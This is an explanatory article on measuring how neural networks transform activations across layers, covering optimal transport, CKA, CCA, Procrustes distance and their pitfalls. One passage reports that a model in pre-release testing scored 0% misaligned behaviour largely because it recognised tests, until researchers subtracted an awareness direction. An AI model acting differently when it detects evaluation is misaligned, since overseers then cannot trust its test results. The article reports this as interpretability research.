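# Optimal transport, information geometry and similarity measures as descriptions of how neural networks compute across layers

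## Layers, activations and what a geometric description claims

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and produces another list, and the last list determines the output, such as a label for a picture or a probability for every word that might come next in a sentence. The list a layer produces for a particular input is called an activation, or hidden state. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so researchers can treat the layers as moving points around and describe this movement geometrically, by how far the points travel or which of them end up close together. Some of their tools are plain distances. Others come from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, and from information geometry, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are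 by how easily one could distinguish them using data.

Researchers hope that such measurements will show which layers a network doesn't need, when it is about to make a mistake, and how to change its behaviour. But the measurements may mostly restate, in geometric terms, what the network does.

### How a vector gets from one layer to the next

In a residual network, a layer adds something to its input and passes on the sum:

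$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + f^{(l)}(x^{(l)})$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is the activation that enters layer l and $f^{(l)}$ is the layer's own computation. If the activation is (1, 0) and the layer computes (0.5, 1), the next layer receives their sum, (1.5, 1). Transformers, the networks behind current language models, work this way too. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), give each token a starting vector called its embedding, and update that vector block by block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, so a large change in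 an activation can be the removal of earlier information rather than a new result.

The formula hides one complication. A transformer block has two main parts, and only one of them, a small network called the MLP, handles each token separately. The other part, attention, moves information between tokens. An attention head adds to token i the vector

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices and the weights $A_{ij}$, which sum to 1 over j, fix how much token i takes from token j. The weights themselves depend on the vectors. Suppose "bank" starts at (1, 0), "river" at (0, 2) and "savings" at (0, −2), that the head gives half its weight to each of the two words in a phrase, and that the matrices change nothing. In "river bank" the head adds (0.5, 1) to "bank", which lands at (1.5, 1). In "savings bank" it lands at (1.5, −1). So there is no single arrow attached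 to the point (1, 0) that tells where a token there will go. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) treats the tokens of a sequence as interacting particles for this reason, and *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) likewise views them as one distribution that the network transforms.

Those two works describe the tokens of a single input, whereas empirical studies usually pool many inputs. Here, "layer cloud" means the set of activations that a collection of inputs produces at one layer. The points in the cloud can be individual activations or averages of them. Quemy (2026), in *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth*, collected activations at 242,015 positions in Wikipedia text and also averaged them by token type, which left 25,268 points. Averaging makes little difference at layer 0, where every "bank" has the same embedding, but from layer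 1 on it merges the river and financial senses of the word.

Some recent models no longer fit the simple formula. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large open-weight models, describes a stream widened from one vector to several, stacked as the rows of a matrix X, with the update

$$X^{(l+1)} = B\,X^{(l)} + C\,f^{(l)}(A\,X^{(l)})$$

Each layer has its own three matrices. $A$ combines the streams into one input for the layer, $C$ distributes the layer's output across the streams, and $B$ mixes the streams with one another. The entries of $B$ are non-negative and each row and column sums to 1, which keeps the signal from growing across layers. Because $B$ mixes the streams, the activations can change even where the layer contributes nothing. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes another design, in which each layer learns a weighted mixture of earlier outputs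 instead of receiving their plain sum. Anyone who measures such a model must first decide which vector counts as the activation. Quemy's models, from the small open Pythia family, have the ordinary single stream.

### Four views of the same activations

Suppose the activations of four inputs at some layer form the corners of a square: A at (1, 1), B at (−1, 1), C at (−1, −1) and D at (1, −1). The rest of the network uses only the first coordinate and outputs "yes" when it is positive, so A and D get "yes" and B and C get "no". Suppose the next layer then transforms the square in one of three ways, while the rest of the network stays the same.

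| What the layer does | Each point's own movement | The cloud as a whole | Distances between inputs | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn, anticlockwise | 2 for every point | unchanged | unchanged | A and C flip |
| Shift by 3 to the right | 3 for every point | 3 further right | unchanged | B and C flip |
| Vertical stretch by a factor of 3 | 2 for every point | a tall rectangle | vertical sides grow from 2 to 6 | none flips |

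Step length and the angle between an input's activations before and after a layer both measure how individual points move. Step length is 2 for both the quarter turn and the stretch, although the turn reverses half the answers and the stretch reverses none. The Wasserstein distance instead measures the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another, over all possible pairings of points. It is zero for the quarter turn because the same corners are occupied afterwards, and the distance does not depend on which point is at which corner. Quemy's transport efficiency divides this least possible movement by the movement the network actually made, which gives 0 for the turn and 1 for the shift and the stretch.

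Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between inputs in two layers and scores their agreement from 0 to 1. It is 1 if the layers' activations differ only by a rotation or a constant shift. The logit lens and the Fisher information metric describe activations through the model's output. The logit lens treats an intermediate activation as if it were the final one, and the Fisher metric measures a small step by the change it causes in the model's output probabilities. A probe, a small classifier trained on one layer's activations, is similar but uses the researcher's classifier in place of the model's remaining layers. It can therefore find a property in the activations that the model never uses.

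The shift in the table is the most common of the three in practice, at least in the one case where someone has measured it carefully. Quemy found that, at most transitions in the smaller of his two Pythia models, the common shift of the whole cloud accounted for 1.5 to 2.5 times as much squared distance as all the token-specific movement together. CKA, by construction, does not detect this shift.

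### What a measure ignores

A distance is a number that measures how far apart two things are. A metric is a distance that is zero only between identical things, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than a detour through a third point. Because of the last condition, the distance from a network's first layer to its last, measured with a metric, can't exceed the sum of the distances between successive layers. KL divergence, a common way to compare two probability distributions, is not a metric because its value can change when the distributions are swapped.

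For activations, the requirement of identity is too strict, because the order in which a network's neurons are numbered doesn't matter. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) therefore starts from the changes a measure should ignore. It puts each network's activations in a matrix with one row per input, and calls a measure invariant to a kind of change if applying such a change to either matrix leaves the score the same. Rotations and reflections preserve the distances and angles between inputs, while scaling everything by one factor preserves only the angles. A general invertible linear change, like the vertical stretch, may preserve neither, but it loses no information because another linear change can undo it.

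CKA doesn't change under rotation, uniform scaling or shifts, but the stretch lowers its standard linear version to 0.78. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, finds weighted sums of coordinates that correlate across two layers. Its score doesn't change under any invertible linear transformation, so it remains 1 after the stretch.

Klabunde and colleagues recount a dispute over whether a similarity measure should ignore all invertible linear changes. Raghu and colleagues argued that it should, because the next layer begins with a linear map and could reverse any of them. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA, objected that such changes affect training, and that a measure that ignores them cannot distinguish representations when there are more dimensions than inputs. For example, suppose four inputs are represented by linearly independent vectors in a space of four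 or more dimensions. Some invertible linear map carries them onto any other such four, so the measure treats all these arrangements as the same. This is normally the case with thousands of dimensions per activation and a few hundred test inputs. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* still favors linear invariance because its aim is different.

That 2026 paper is about identifiability, or how far a model's outputs determine its internal vectors. For that question, it is natural to disregard linear changes to those vectors.

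Ignoring rotations is safer when comparing two networks. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The argument is weaker between two layers of one network, because the later matrices stay fixed. The quarter turn above reversed two of four answers, yet CKA was 1. At the output, such invariance makes no sense. Klabunde and colleagues note that a measure that ignores column order would treat two models as equivalent even when each gives 100% probability to a different class.

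### Describing, explaining and being of use

"The layer rotated the cloud of activations by ninety degrees" is a description. We can check it by calculation, but it is compatible with many accounts of what the rotation is for. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require more of an explanation. It must answer a "why" question, and its steps must match the model's, so that the intermediate activations it predicts are close to the real ones. Matching the final output is not enough, since two programs can sort the same list by different methods. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished the goal of a computation from its algorithm and from the hardware that runs it. In his terms, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to match the model's algorithm.

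If a description of a layer's computation has to predict activations, a similarity score of 0.98 between two layers doesn't qualify, because it doesn't predict any. A transport map comes closer because it predicts where each point will go. Quemy notes that if a layer follows the optimal map, a single convex function describes what the layer does to every token. We still wouldn't know why the layer learned that function.

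A network may not use the geometry that a researcher finds in it. In *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) warn that structure can be easy to read off and still play no part in producing the output. They tested this by editing activations in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 144 calendar questions of the form "two months from March is". To move an activation from one month towards another, they added the difference between the two months' average activations. Edits at the month token shifted the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, while edits at the last token, where the answer forms, worked mainly in the last third. On ordinary text, the angles between activations in those late layers tracked differences in the models' predictions, but the lengths of the activations largely did not. A measure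 based on length would therefore have recorded a lot of variation in those layers that has little to do with the model's next prediction.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, give a case where a similarity score and an intervention disagree. They trained a 781-million-parameter language model with four parallel residual streams, zeroed two streams at a time, restored one of the pair, and recorded how much of the damage to the output the restoration undid. Streams 1 and 3 had relatively high CKA. Yet restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage on average, and restoring stream 1 only 67%. With streams 0 and 2 the figures were closer, at 81% and 75%. This is one small model, and all the figures are averages over layers, but two streams that CKA scores as alike were clearly not interchangeable. (The paper describes CKA as ignoring any invertible linear change, which is wrong,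 as the stretched square shows. The experiment does not depend on it.)

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports a similar gap in how models represent numbers and categories. The geometry was easiest to read in one layer, but a different layer did the computation. One reason for such gaps may be that the geometry comes from the data. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) cites research in which the statistics of the training text are enough to make a model arrange a concept in a particular shape, and says there has been too little research, only "minimal work", on whether the shape affects behaviour.

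Some of that work now exists, and its results are mixed. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits one curved surface to a model's activations and another to its output probabilities. Moving an activation along the first surface made the outputs follow the second, whereas moving it in a straight line took it off the surface and produced unnatural outputs. Conversely, edits chosen only to produce natural outputs moved the activations along their curved surface. This is good evidence that the geometry bears on behaviour in the tasks studied, but weaker evidence that anyone who wants to change a model should start from the geometry, since straight-line steering is also a geometric method.

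Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, call this kind of comparison "grading on a curve". They want researchers to compare their methods with prompting and fine-tuning, which need no theory of the model's internals. They cite the AxBench benchmark, where prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. They also want interventions to change their target without affecting unrelated behaviour, and findings to hold for other models.

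1. Does the measurement predict what happens when someone alters the model? If two layers score as nearly identical, deleting one should do little harm. Step length already fails on the square, where the same value goes with two reversed answers and with none.
2. Does it beat a simpler measure? A Wasserstein distance that ranks layers in the same order as the average step length has added computing time and nothing else.
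3. Does it beat testing the model directly? To learn whether a 32-layer model can spare a layer, one can remove each in turn and run the model 32 times.

The last question sets the hardest standard, though direct testing does not always work better. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a case from Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become good at telling a test from real use, so the direct test no longer worked. Researchers partly repaired it by subtracting a direction associated with that awareness from the activations, which raised the rate to about 8%.

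The same team reports less success with sparse autoencoders, which represent an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It spent much of 2024 on them and got better at reconstructing activations, but could not say how useful a given improvement was. It learned more from testing them on tasks. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built on the dictionary would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It advises trying the simplest methods first and adding complexity only once those have failed.

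Not everyone thinks research should be judged by its usefulness. One reader replied to the DeepMind post that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau's similar defence of curiosity-driven research and say they do not disagree with it. On this view, a table of similarity scores is worth having even if it has no application. But an engineer who deletes a layer because of the table is predicting how the model will behave without it, and running the model will test that prediction.

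## Centered kernel alignment and related similarity scores

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between inputs in two layers instead of comparing individual neurons, so researchers can use it on layers of different widths. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues brought it into the study of neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), and it is still widely used.

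### From activations to a score

The matrix X holds one layer's activations for n inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The matrix Y holds another layer's activations for the same inputs, in the same order. The computation then takes three steps.

1. Subtract its average from every column, so that each layer cloud is centered on the origin.
2. Take the inner product of every pair of rows in X (multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up). This gives an n × n table, $XX^\top$, whose entries are positive where two activations point in similar directions, zero where they are at right angles and negative where they point apart. Do the same for Y.
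3. Treat each table as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine of the angle between the two lists: multiply matching entries, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists.

With a little algebra the result becomes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is the linear version. Other versions replace the inner product with a different similarity function, or kernel, but Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from both kinds they tried in most experiments. Many papers write the formula with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which here is just the numerator divided by (n − 1)². That factor cancels.

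Centering makes the score invariant to any common shift of the cloud. Rotations and reflections don't change the score because they preserve inner products, and the division in step 3 removes overall scale. None of the three steps removes a stretch in one direction, so it changes the score.

The square from the previous section has corners A (1, 1), B (−1, 1), C (−1, −1) and D (1, −1), so it is already centered. Suppose one layer stretches the first feature tenfold and another deletes the second. Each kind of pair below accounts for four of the 16 entries in a table.

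| Pair of inputs | Square | First feature stretched tenfold | Second feature deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input with itself | 2 | 101 | 1 |
| Differing in the first feature (A and B) | 0 | −99 | −1 |
| Differing in the second feature (A and D) | 0 | 99 | 1 |
| Differing in both (A and C) | −2 | −101 | −1 |

For the deletion, the products of matching entries add up to 4 × (2 + 0 + 0 + 2) = 16. The lists have lengths √32 and 4, so CKA is 16 / (4√32), or about 0.707. The same calculation for the stretch gives 0.714. The scores are nearly equal even though the stretch is reversible and the deletion puts A and D on the same point, where no later layer can separate them.

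Deleting the second feature from the stretched square causes the same loss as before, but CKA between the stretched square and what remains of it is 0.99995.

Kornblith and colleagues give a second form of the formula that explains this:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

Here $u_1, u_2, \dots$ are the principal components of X, the patterns across inputs that account for its spread, and $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variance each explains. The $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ are the same for Y. After the stretch, the second feature has a hundredth of the first one's variance. Since the variances enter squared, it has about a ten-thousandth of the influence on the score. CKA therefore mostly compares the directions in which the activations vary most, whether or not the model depends on them.

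Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats all directions alike. After finding the two weighted sums, one from each layer, that correlate most strongly, it looks for further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the squared correlations. The orthogonal Procrustes distance takes yet another approach. It rotates or reflects one centered cloud until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures what separation is left:

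$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F$$

where Q ranges over all rotations and reflections. Because the scale of the activations stays in, doubling both clouds doubles the distance.

| Change | Is information lost? | CKA | CCA (mean squared correlation) | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch the square's first feature tenfold | no | 0.714 | 1 | 18 |
| Delete the square's second feature | yes | 0.707 | 1 | 2 |
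| Delete the second feature after the stretch | yes | 0.99995 | 1 | 2 |

None of the three columns tracks the loss. CCA is 1 even for the deletions, because it averages over the dimensions of the narrower layer, and the one feature left there correlates perfectly with the original. The Procrustes distance is largest for the only harmless change.

One reason to prefer CKA is its performance on a test proposed by Kornblith and colleagues that doesn't depend on anyone's intuition about invariance. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy, which ought to be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for CCA and its variants. The gap was smaller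 on transformers, where all the measures performed reasonably well. The test also checks only whether a measure can match corresponding layers, so a high score doesn't show that the measure can detect when a layer has discarded information.

### Heatmaps of layer similarity

To compare layers across a whole network, researchers compute CKA for every pair of layers and plot the scores as a heatmap, with depth along both axes. The diagonal is always 1 because it compares each layer with itself, and the heatmap is symmetric about it. A band of high scores along the diagonal means that activations change gradually with depth, so neighbouring layers are similar but distant ones are not. A square block of high scores means that a run of consecutive layers has similar activations.

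The similarity map also depends on where in each layer one takes the activations. Kornblith and colleagues found a grid pattern in residual networks because they measured both after each residual addition and inside the blocks. Activations after an addition resembled one another, while those inside the blocks did not. Plotting only one kind of site gives a smoother map of the same network. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) uses 11 sites in each transformer layer, including the attention queries, keys and values and several points inside the MLP. For a 32-layer model, this gives a similarity matrix with 352 rows and 61,776 distinct pairs of sites.

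The full calculation needs the activations of every input in memory at once. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, got round this by averaging the HSIC terms over batches of 256 images, with an estimator whose result doesn't depend on batch size. (The ordinary estimator is biased when inputs are few.)

The best-known heatmaps date from 2019 to 2022 and show image classifiers of that period. Kornblith and colleagues took a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, and repeated its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but going further hurt it. In the eightfold network, more than half the layers scored as very similar to the last one. They also trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, and accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network.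 In this case, the separate accuracy measurement confirmed that the later layers had stopped refining the activations, as the heatmap suggested.

Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar in ResNets, which are convolutional networks with residual connections. As the networks became wider or deeper, a large bright square, which they called the block structure, appeared on the heatmap, mostly in the later layers. It depended on the network's size relative to the amount of training data, since narrower networks also developed it when trained on fewer images. Inside the square, a single principal component accounted for most of the variance and passed from layer to layer, and subtracting it nearly erased the square. Classifiers trained on these layers barely improved with depth, and some of the residual blocks could be removed with little loss of accuracy, but each layer was still computing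 a nonlinear function of its input. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights all had the square, but their activations in those layers were highly dissimilar.

*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traces the block structure, the bright square in a CKA heatmap, to a small group of images, which makes it much less interesting as a fact about computation. Most images contributed little to the dominant component of the activations, but this group had values orders of magnitude above the median. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in an identical network with a different random initialization. Their activation vectors were very long and pointed in similar directions. Leaving the most extreme 10% of images out of the analysis removed the block structure in all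 three networks examined, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

A few inputs can largely determine CKA. For example, four inputs might lie at the corners of a square, with two features that each equal 1 or −1. If one layer keeps only the first feature and another keeps only the second, their CKA is 0. Suppose a fifth input has zero for both features, but both layers place it 10 units out along an extra, shared direction. CKA then rises to 0.9975, even though the two layers still arrange the original four inputs as differently as before.

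Nguyen and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing the images and the training. Solid blue images produced even longer activations in the network that responded to blue backgrounds, but solid white images did not. Randomly altering colours during training weakened the block structure. A penalty on the dominant component removed the block structure without hurting performance on new images.

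Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, also used heatmaps to compare ResNets with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The ResNet heatmaps showed distinct early and late stages, whereas the transformer heatmaps were nearly uniform across layers. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a transformer's. They linked this to attention, which lets even the first layers of a transformer combine distant parts of an image. Subsets of first-layer attention heads that drew on more distant parts of the image were less similar to the early ResNet layers.

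To test the cause of the uniformity more directly, they retrained transformers without the residual connections in one chosen block. The heatmap split in two at that block, with little similarity between the layers on either side. Removing the connections from a middle block lowered performance by about 4%. So the residual connections cause much of the uniformity. This makes sense because when each layer adds a short vector to a long one, the sum resembles the long one. A uniform heatmap therefore partly reflects the architecture, and the short additions may still matter a great deal to the output.

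More recent work uses the same kind of heatmap for other comparisons. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies language models that fill in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, and reports a bright diagonal, with nearby layers more alike than distant ones. The average angle between each token's activations in two layers showed the same pattern. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, put training time on both axes and compared a single layer with itself over as many as 4,000 passes through the data. In a vision transformer, bright squares appeared at the same times in different layers and lined up with phases of training, such as the memorisation of unusual examples. The layers of a ResNet were less synchronised. The match with training phases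 is a little weaker as evidence than it looks, because Sharon and Dar used the heatmaps to help place one of the phase boundaries by hand.

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares each layer before and after fine-tuning and finds the largest changes in the later layers. It takes a score of 1 to mean that fine-tuning left the activations unchanged, but activations that had been rotated, shifted or uniformly rescaled would also score 1.

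### Agreement between linear decoders

CKA has a second interpretation that makes no mention of geometry. Suppose someone wants to read a quantity z, with one value per input, from a layer's activations by means of a weighted sum of neurons. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, chose the weights w that make

$$\frac{1}{n}\,z^\top Xw-\frac{b}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

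as large as possible. The first term rewards a readout Xw that matches the target, and the second penalises large weights. The best weights are proportional to $X^\top z$, so the best readout is proportional to $XX^\top z$, which is the table of inner products from step 2 applied to the target. Doing the same for the other layer gives a readout proportional to $YY^\top z$. Harvey and colleagues then took the inner product of the two readouts and averaged it over random targets with equal variance and no correlation between inputs. After normalization, the result is exactly linear CKA.

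Changing the penalty on the decoder produces the other scores. Penalizing the variance of the readout instead of the size of the weights gives the mean squared canonical correlation. Mixing the two penalties gives ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear predictor. Disagreements about which changes a score should ignore are therefore partly disagreements about which decoder to assume. For example, reading a low-variance feature requires large weights, which a penalty on weights discourages, so CKA discounts that feature.

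In the stretched square, one target separates A and D from B and C, which is the first feature, and another separates A and B from C and D, which is the second. The first target's readout is a hundred times as strong as the second's, so deleting the second feature eliminates the second readout but barely changes the average. A third target separates A and C from B and D. No weighted sum can read it from the square, so it contributes nothing to the score, although a nonlinear layer could compute it from the same activations.

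If two layers have high CKA, a randomly chosen target will tend to have similar readouts from both, provided the decoder is linear and large weights are penalized. High CKA is only weak evidence about any one target, and the targets people care about, such as whether a sentence is true or which of two answers a model will give, are hardly random. Harvey and colleagues suggest choosing a fixed set of targets that suit the comparison, which seems right when the model's purpose is known. They also derive the highest and lowest agreement over all possible targets. The lowest value is less useful because centering makes the readout of a constant target zero in every layer, so the minimum can never be above zero.

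The decoding result also doesn't show that the network uses the information a decoder can read. Harvey and colleagues treat decodability as at most an imperfect proxy for function. Some papers that use CKA make stronger claims. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), which proposes a way to merge the layers of language models, describes the score as capturing "functional equivalence". The decoding result doesn't support that claim. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), a study of how language models learn grammars, is more careful and notes that CKA does not identify which features two models share. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 language models and reports that models can have similar activations but reason differently.

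Procrustes distance is stricter than scores in the CKA family. Harvey and colleagues prove that, after suitable normalization, a small Procrustes distance between two layers guarantees a small average difference between their readouts, but that the converse can fail when the layers differ in many dimensions at once. Suppose a layer deletes one feature whose squared values sum to 0.25 over the inputs. The Procrustes distance is √0.25 = 0.5, and the average squared difference between readouts is 0.25² = 0.0625. If the layer instead deletes a hundred features whose squared values each sum to 0.0025, the Procrustes distance is still 0.5, but the average squared difference is only 0.000625. A score in the CKA family can therefore miss the loss of many small features that Procrustes distance would detect.

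### Depth as a path

A measure of how far apart two layers are makes it possible to treat a network as a path from input to output and ask how long or straight it is. However, subtracting CKA from 1 does not give a metric, because a detour can be shorter than the direct route. The result is 0.28586 between the square and the stretched square, and 0.00005 between the stretched square and the version without the second feature. These add up to 0.28591, which is less than the 0.29289 between the square and the version without the second feature.

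Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, tested a formula from earlier work, 1 minus the average canonical correlation. They found at least one violation of the triangle inequality for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions, and for 10,128 of 100,000 pairs sampled from a large collection of image classifiers. With such violations, clustering methods that assume a metric can group regions or networks wrongly. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and using the angle itself, the arccosine of CKA, gives a true metric. Similar changes turn CCA and Procrustes scores into metrics.

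In the example, the angle from the square to the stretched square is 44.43°, the angle from the stretched square to the deletion is 0.57°, and the direct angle is 45°. The first two angles now add up exactly to the third because the stretched square lies on the shortest path between the other two. These lengths are also a reason to be cautious about the whole idea, since almost all of the distance comes from the step that loses nothing, not the step that destroys a feature.

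A metric on its own doesn't give directions. Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks as Paths Through the Space of Representations*, obtained them by noticing that angular CKA has a familiar shape. After centering and scaling to length 1, every table of inner products is a point on a sphere, and the distance between two layers is the arc between their points. Shortest paths, or geodesics, are then arcs of great circles, as on a globe. If Ω is the angle between the normalized tables $G_X$ and $G_Y$, the point a fraction t of the way along is

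$$\frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,G_X+\frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,G_Y$$

One can also measure the angle between one layer's step and the next, and how much of a step moves towards a chosen target. Since CKA is never negative, the angle between two layers is at most 90°, or about 1.57 radians.

Lange and colleagues applied this to image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They used 1,000 test images, with the raw pixels as the start of the path and the correct labels as its end. The paths turned by roughly 90° at nearly every block, although the researchers had expected training to straighten them. The turns were slightly gentler at the start of training and approached a right angle as the network learned. Only the later layers moved noticeably towards the labels.

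They then split each step into progress along the geodesic to the labels and deviation perpendicular to it. Across the networks they compared, 0.1 radians of progress typically came with about 0.3 radians of deviation, so a typical step pointed about 72° away from the geodesic. Deeper networks took smaller steps, and among networks of equal depth, wider ones deviated less. ResNets of different sizes followed roughly the same path when plotted against relative depth. In the VGG networks, which lack residual connections, progress depended more on the absolute number of layers.

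Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so right angles are less remarkable than they sound. Lange and colleagues reply that this cannot explain why the turns became more perpendicular during training. That is a fair point about the trend, but it does not show whether the angles in a trained network reflect different layers doing different parts of the computation.

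The detours are also hard to interpret as inefficiency. Lange and colleagues found them with the other metrics they tried too, and offer three possible reasons: the metrics may not reflect how hard a transformation is to compute, the networks may be inefficient, or the architecture may rule out the direct route. They think the third must be at least partly true, since the space of tables generally has more dimensions than a block has adjustable parameters. With 1,000 images, a symmetric table has about half a million independent entries, and a single block can't change them all independently. They also doubt that a measure of computational difficulty should be symmetric, since a function can be easy to compute but hard to invert.

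Williams and colleagues used their metrics to measure the distances between 2,000 image classifiers at the same layer, then predicted each network's test accuracy from those distances. Even the first layer gave moderately good predictions, although its design was identical in every network. The geometry therefore carries information about performance, at least across a large collection of related models. However, running a network on the test images gives its accuracy directly.

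## When similarity scores mislead

Two layers filled with independent random numbers have a CKA score of about 0.5 if each has as many neurons as there are inputs, so a score of 0.5 is not by itself evidence of partial agreement between two layers.

### Scores above zero for unrelated activations

Suppose every activation in two layers, X and Y, consists of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The numerator of CKA adds up the squared covariances between each neuron in one layer and each neuron in the other. The true covariances are all zero. An estimate from n inputs will be a little too high or too low, with an expected square of 1/(n − 1), and squared errors can't cancel. If both layers have d neurons, there are d² pairs, so for centered X and Y

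$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert \frac{1}{n-1}\,X^\top Y\right\rVert_F^2=\frac{d^2}{n-1}$$

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove this result, with the product of the two widths in place of d² when the layers differ in size. CKA then divides by the same kind of sum for each layer paired with itself. That sum also includes the neurons' own variances, and for normally distributed activations it comes to d(n + d)/(n − 1). The ratio is

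$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d}{n+d}$$

which is 0.5 when d = n. With 4,096 neurons and 200 inputs, unrelated layers score about 0.95. It takes about 100,000 inputs to bring that down to 0.04.

Real activations are less exposed than these figures suggest, because a few directions usually account for much of their variance. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along the principal components, the same calculation gives γ/(n + γ), where

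$$\gamma=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

is the effective number of dimensions. It equals d when all directions vary equally and approaches 1 when a single direction dominates.

*Convergence Without Understanding* used ordinary CKA to compare language models on reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.897 on about 200 problems that most of the models failed, 0.830 on a similar number that most of them solved, and 0.912 on the five that every model solved. The last figure is nearly worthless because, with five inputs, unrelated activations with an effective dimension of only 20 would score 0.8. The two larger groups are about the same size, so sample size can't explain the gap between them, but a difference in effective dimension could. Models with random weights also had higher CKA with one another (0.864) than trained models did (0.612). Some of the similarity between untrained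 models may be real, since they still receive the same text.

Neuroscientists often have far more measurements per input than inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared two image classifiers with brain recordings of people viewing the same pictures. Shuffling the recordings so that each was paired with the wrong picture lowered ordinary CKA only slightly for fMRI scans and not at all for MEG, which records the brain's magnetic fields. A corrected version of CKA gave zero for the shuffled data. When the recordings were paired with the right pictures, corrected CKA was small but positive for fMRI and still zero for MEG.

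A second inflation arises when researchers compare two models by their best-matching layers. A 32-layer model and a 24-layer model offer 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above the average one. If chance scores have mean μ and spread σ, the expected maximum over M pairs is at most

$$\mu+C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant C. This grows slowly. Going from 2 layers in each model to 128 multiplies the square root by only about 2.6. But deeper models also tend to be wider, so both inflations favor larger models, which is awkward for anyone asking whether models become more alike as they grow.

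### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues measure what the score would be if the two layers had nothing in common, using the real activations.

1. Compute the score with the inputs correctly matched.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that its activations go with the wrong inputs, and compute the score again. Do this 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores and take the 191st as a threshold τ. Unrelated layers will exceed it at most 5% of the time.
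4. Rescale the original score s, so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

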